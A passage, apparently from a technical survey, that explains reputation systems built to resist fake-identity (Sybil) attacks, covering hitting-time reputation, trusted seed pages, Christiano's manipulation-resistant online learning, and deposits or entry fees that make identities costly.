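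Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008) propose a reputation measure for networks such as the web in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*. A program starts at a random page and follows random links, but before each step it has a 15% chance of restarting at a random page. A page's reputation is the probability that the program reaches it before the first restart. A page can't raise its own reputation by changing its outgoing links, because these matter only after the program has arrived. Under PageRank, Google's original ranking method, two pages can often raise their scores three- or fourfold by linking only to each other.

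False pages can help an attacker only if the program sometimes starts at them. Suppose a network has 1,000 honest pages and an attacker adds 9,000 false ones, all linking to one target page. If the program is equally likely to start at any page, it starts at a false one 90% of the time and follows the link to the target with probability 85%. The target's reputation is at least 0.9 · 0.85, or about 77%. If the program starts only from a fixed set of trusted pages, the 9,000 false pages add nothing to the target's reputation.

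A trusted page may still link to the attacker by mistake. The attacker can then pass reputation on to other accounts, but Hopcroft and Sheldon prove that the total it passes on is at most 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times its own reputation, however many accounts it has. Limiting harm this way is a weaker goal than Cheng and Friedman's, which is to rule out any gain.

In the thermometer example, a server that trusts agent 1 can follow its links to agent 2 and ignore the other three. But if agent 1 is compromised, the same method leads the server to the attacker. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) describes a trade-off between resisting false identities, needing no trusted party and working for many kinds of contribution.

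*Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (Christiano, 2017) uses a social network in a similar way. In related problems of choosing whose advice to follow, the extra regret per user after k decisions is roughly √(k · m), where m is the share of manipulative users. With a map of friendships, m can instead be the share of honest users' friends who are manipulative. If 90% of accounts are false but only 1% of honest users' friends are, the bound for k = 1 falls from about 0.95 to 0.1. This only works if honest users have many friends and are careful about whom they accept.

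### Making identities cost something

If identities cost money, an attacker's budget limits how many they can buy, and the designer can use that limit as n in the Influence Limiter. An attacker with $10,000 can buy 10,000 identities at $1 each. With c = 1, the honest rater in the earlier example then needs 23 correct ratings to gain full influence. Allowing for ten times as many identities would raise this to 29. Because the number of correct ratings needed grows only logarithmically with n, a rough estimate of the attacker's budget is enough.

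The price also has to exceed what an attacker can gain from each identity. Christiano suggested in 2014 that a new user could pay a deposit of at least ρ before every interaction with an established user and get it back if the interaction went well. An attacker who cheated under a new name would lose the deposit. The deposit has to be small enough for honest newcomers to afford, and someone has to decide whether the interaction went well. Christiano's 2017 dissertation still lists as an open problem how to charge entry fees and redistribute them so that adding malicious users does not harm honest users.
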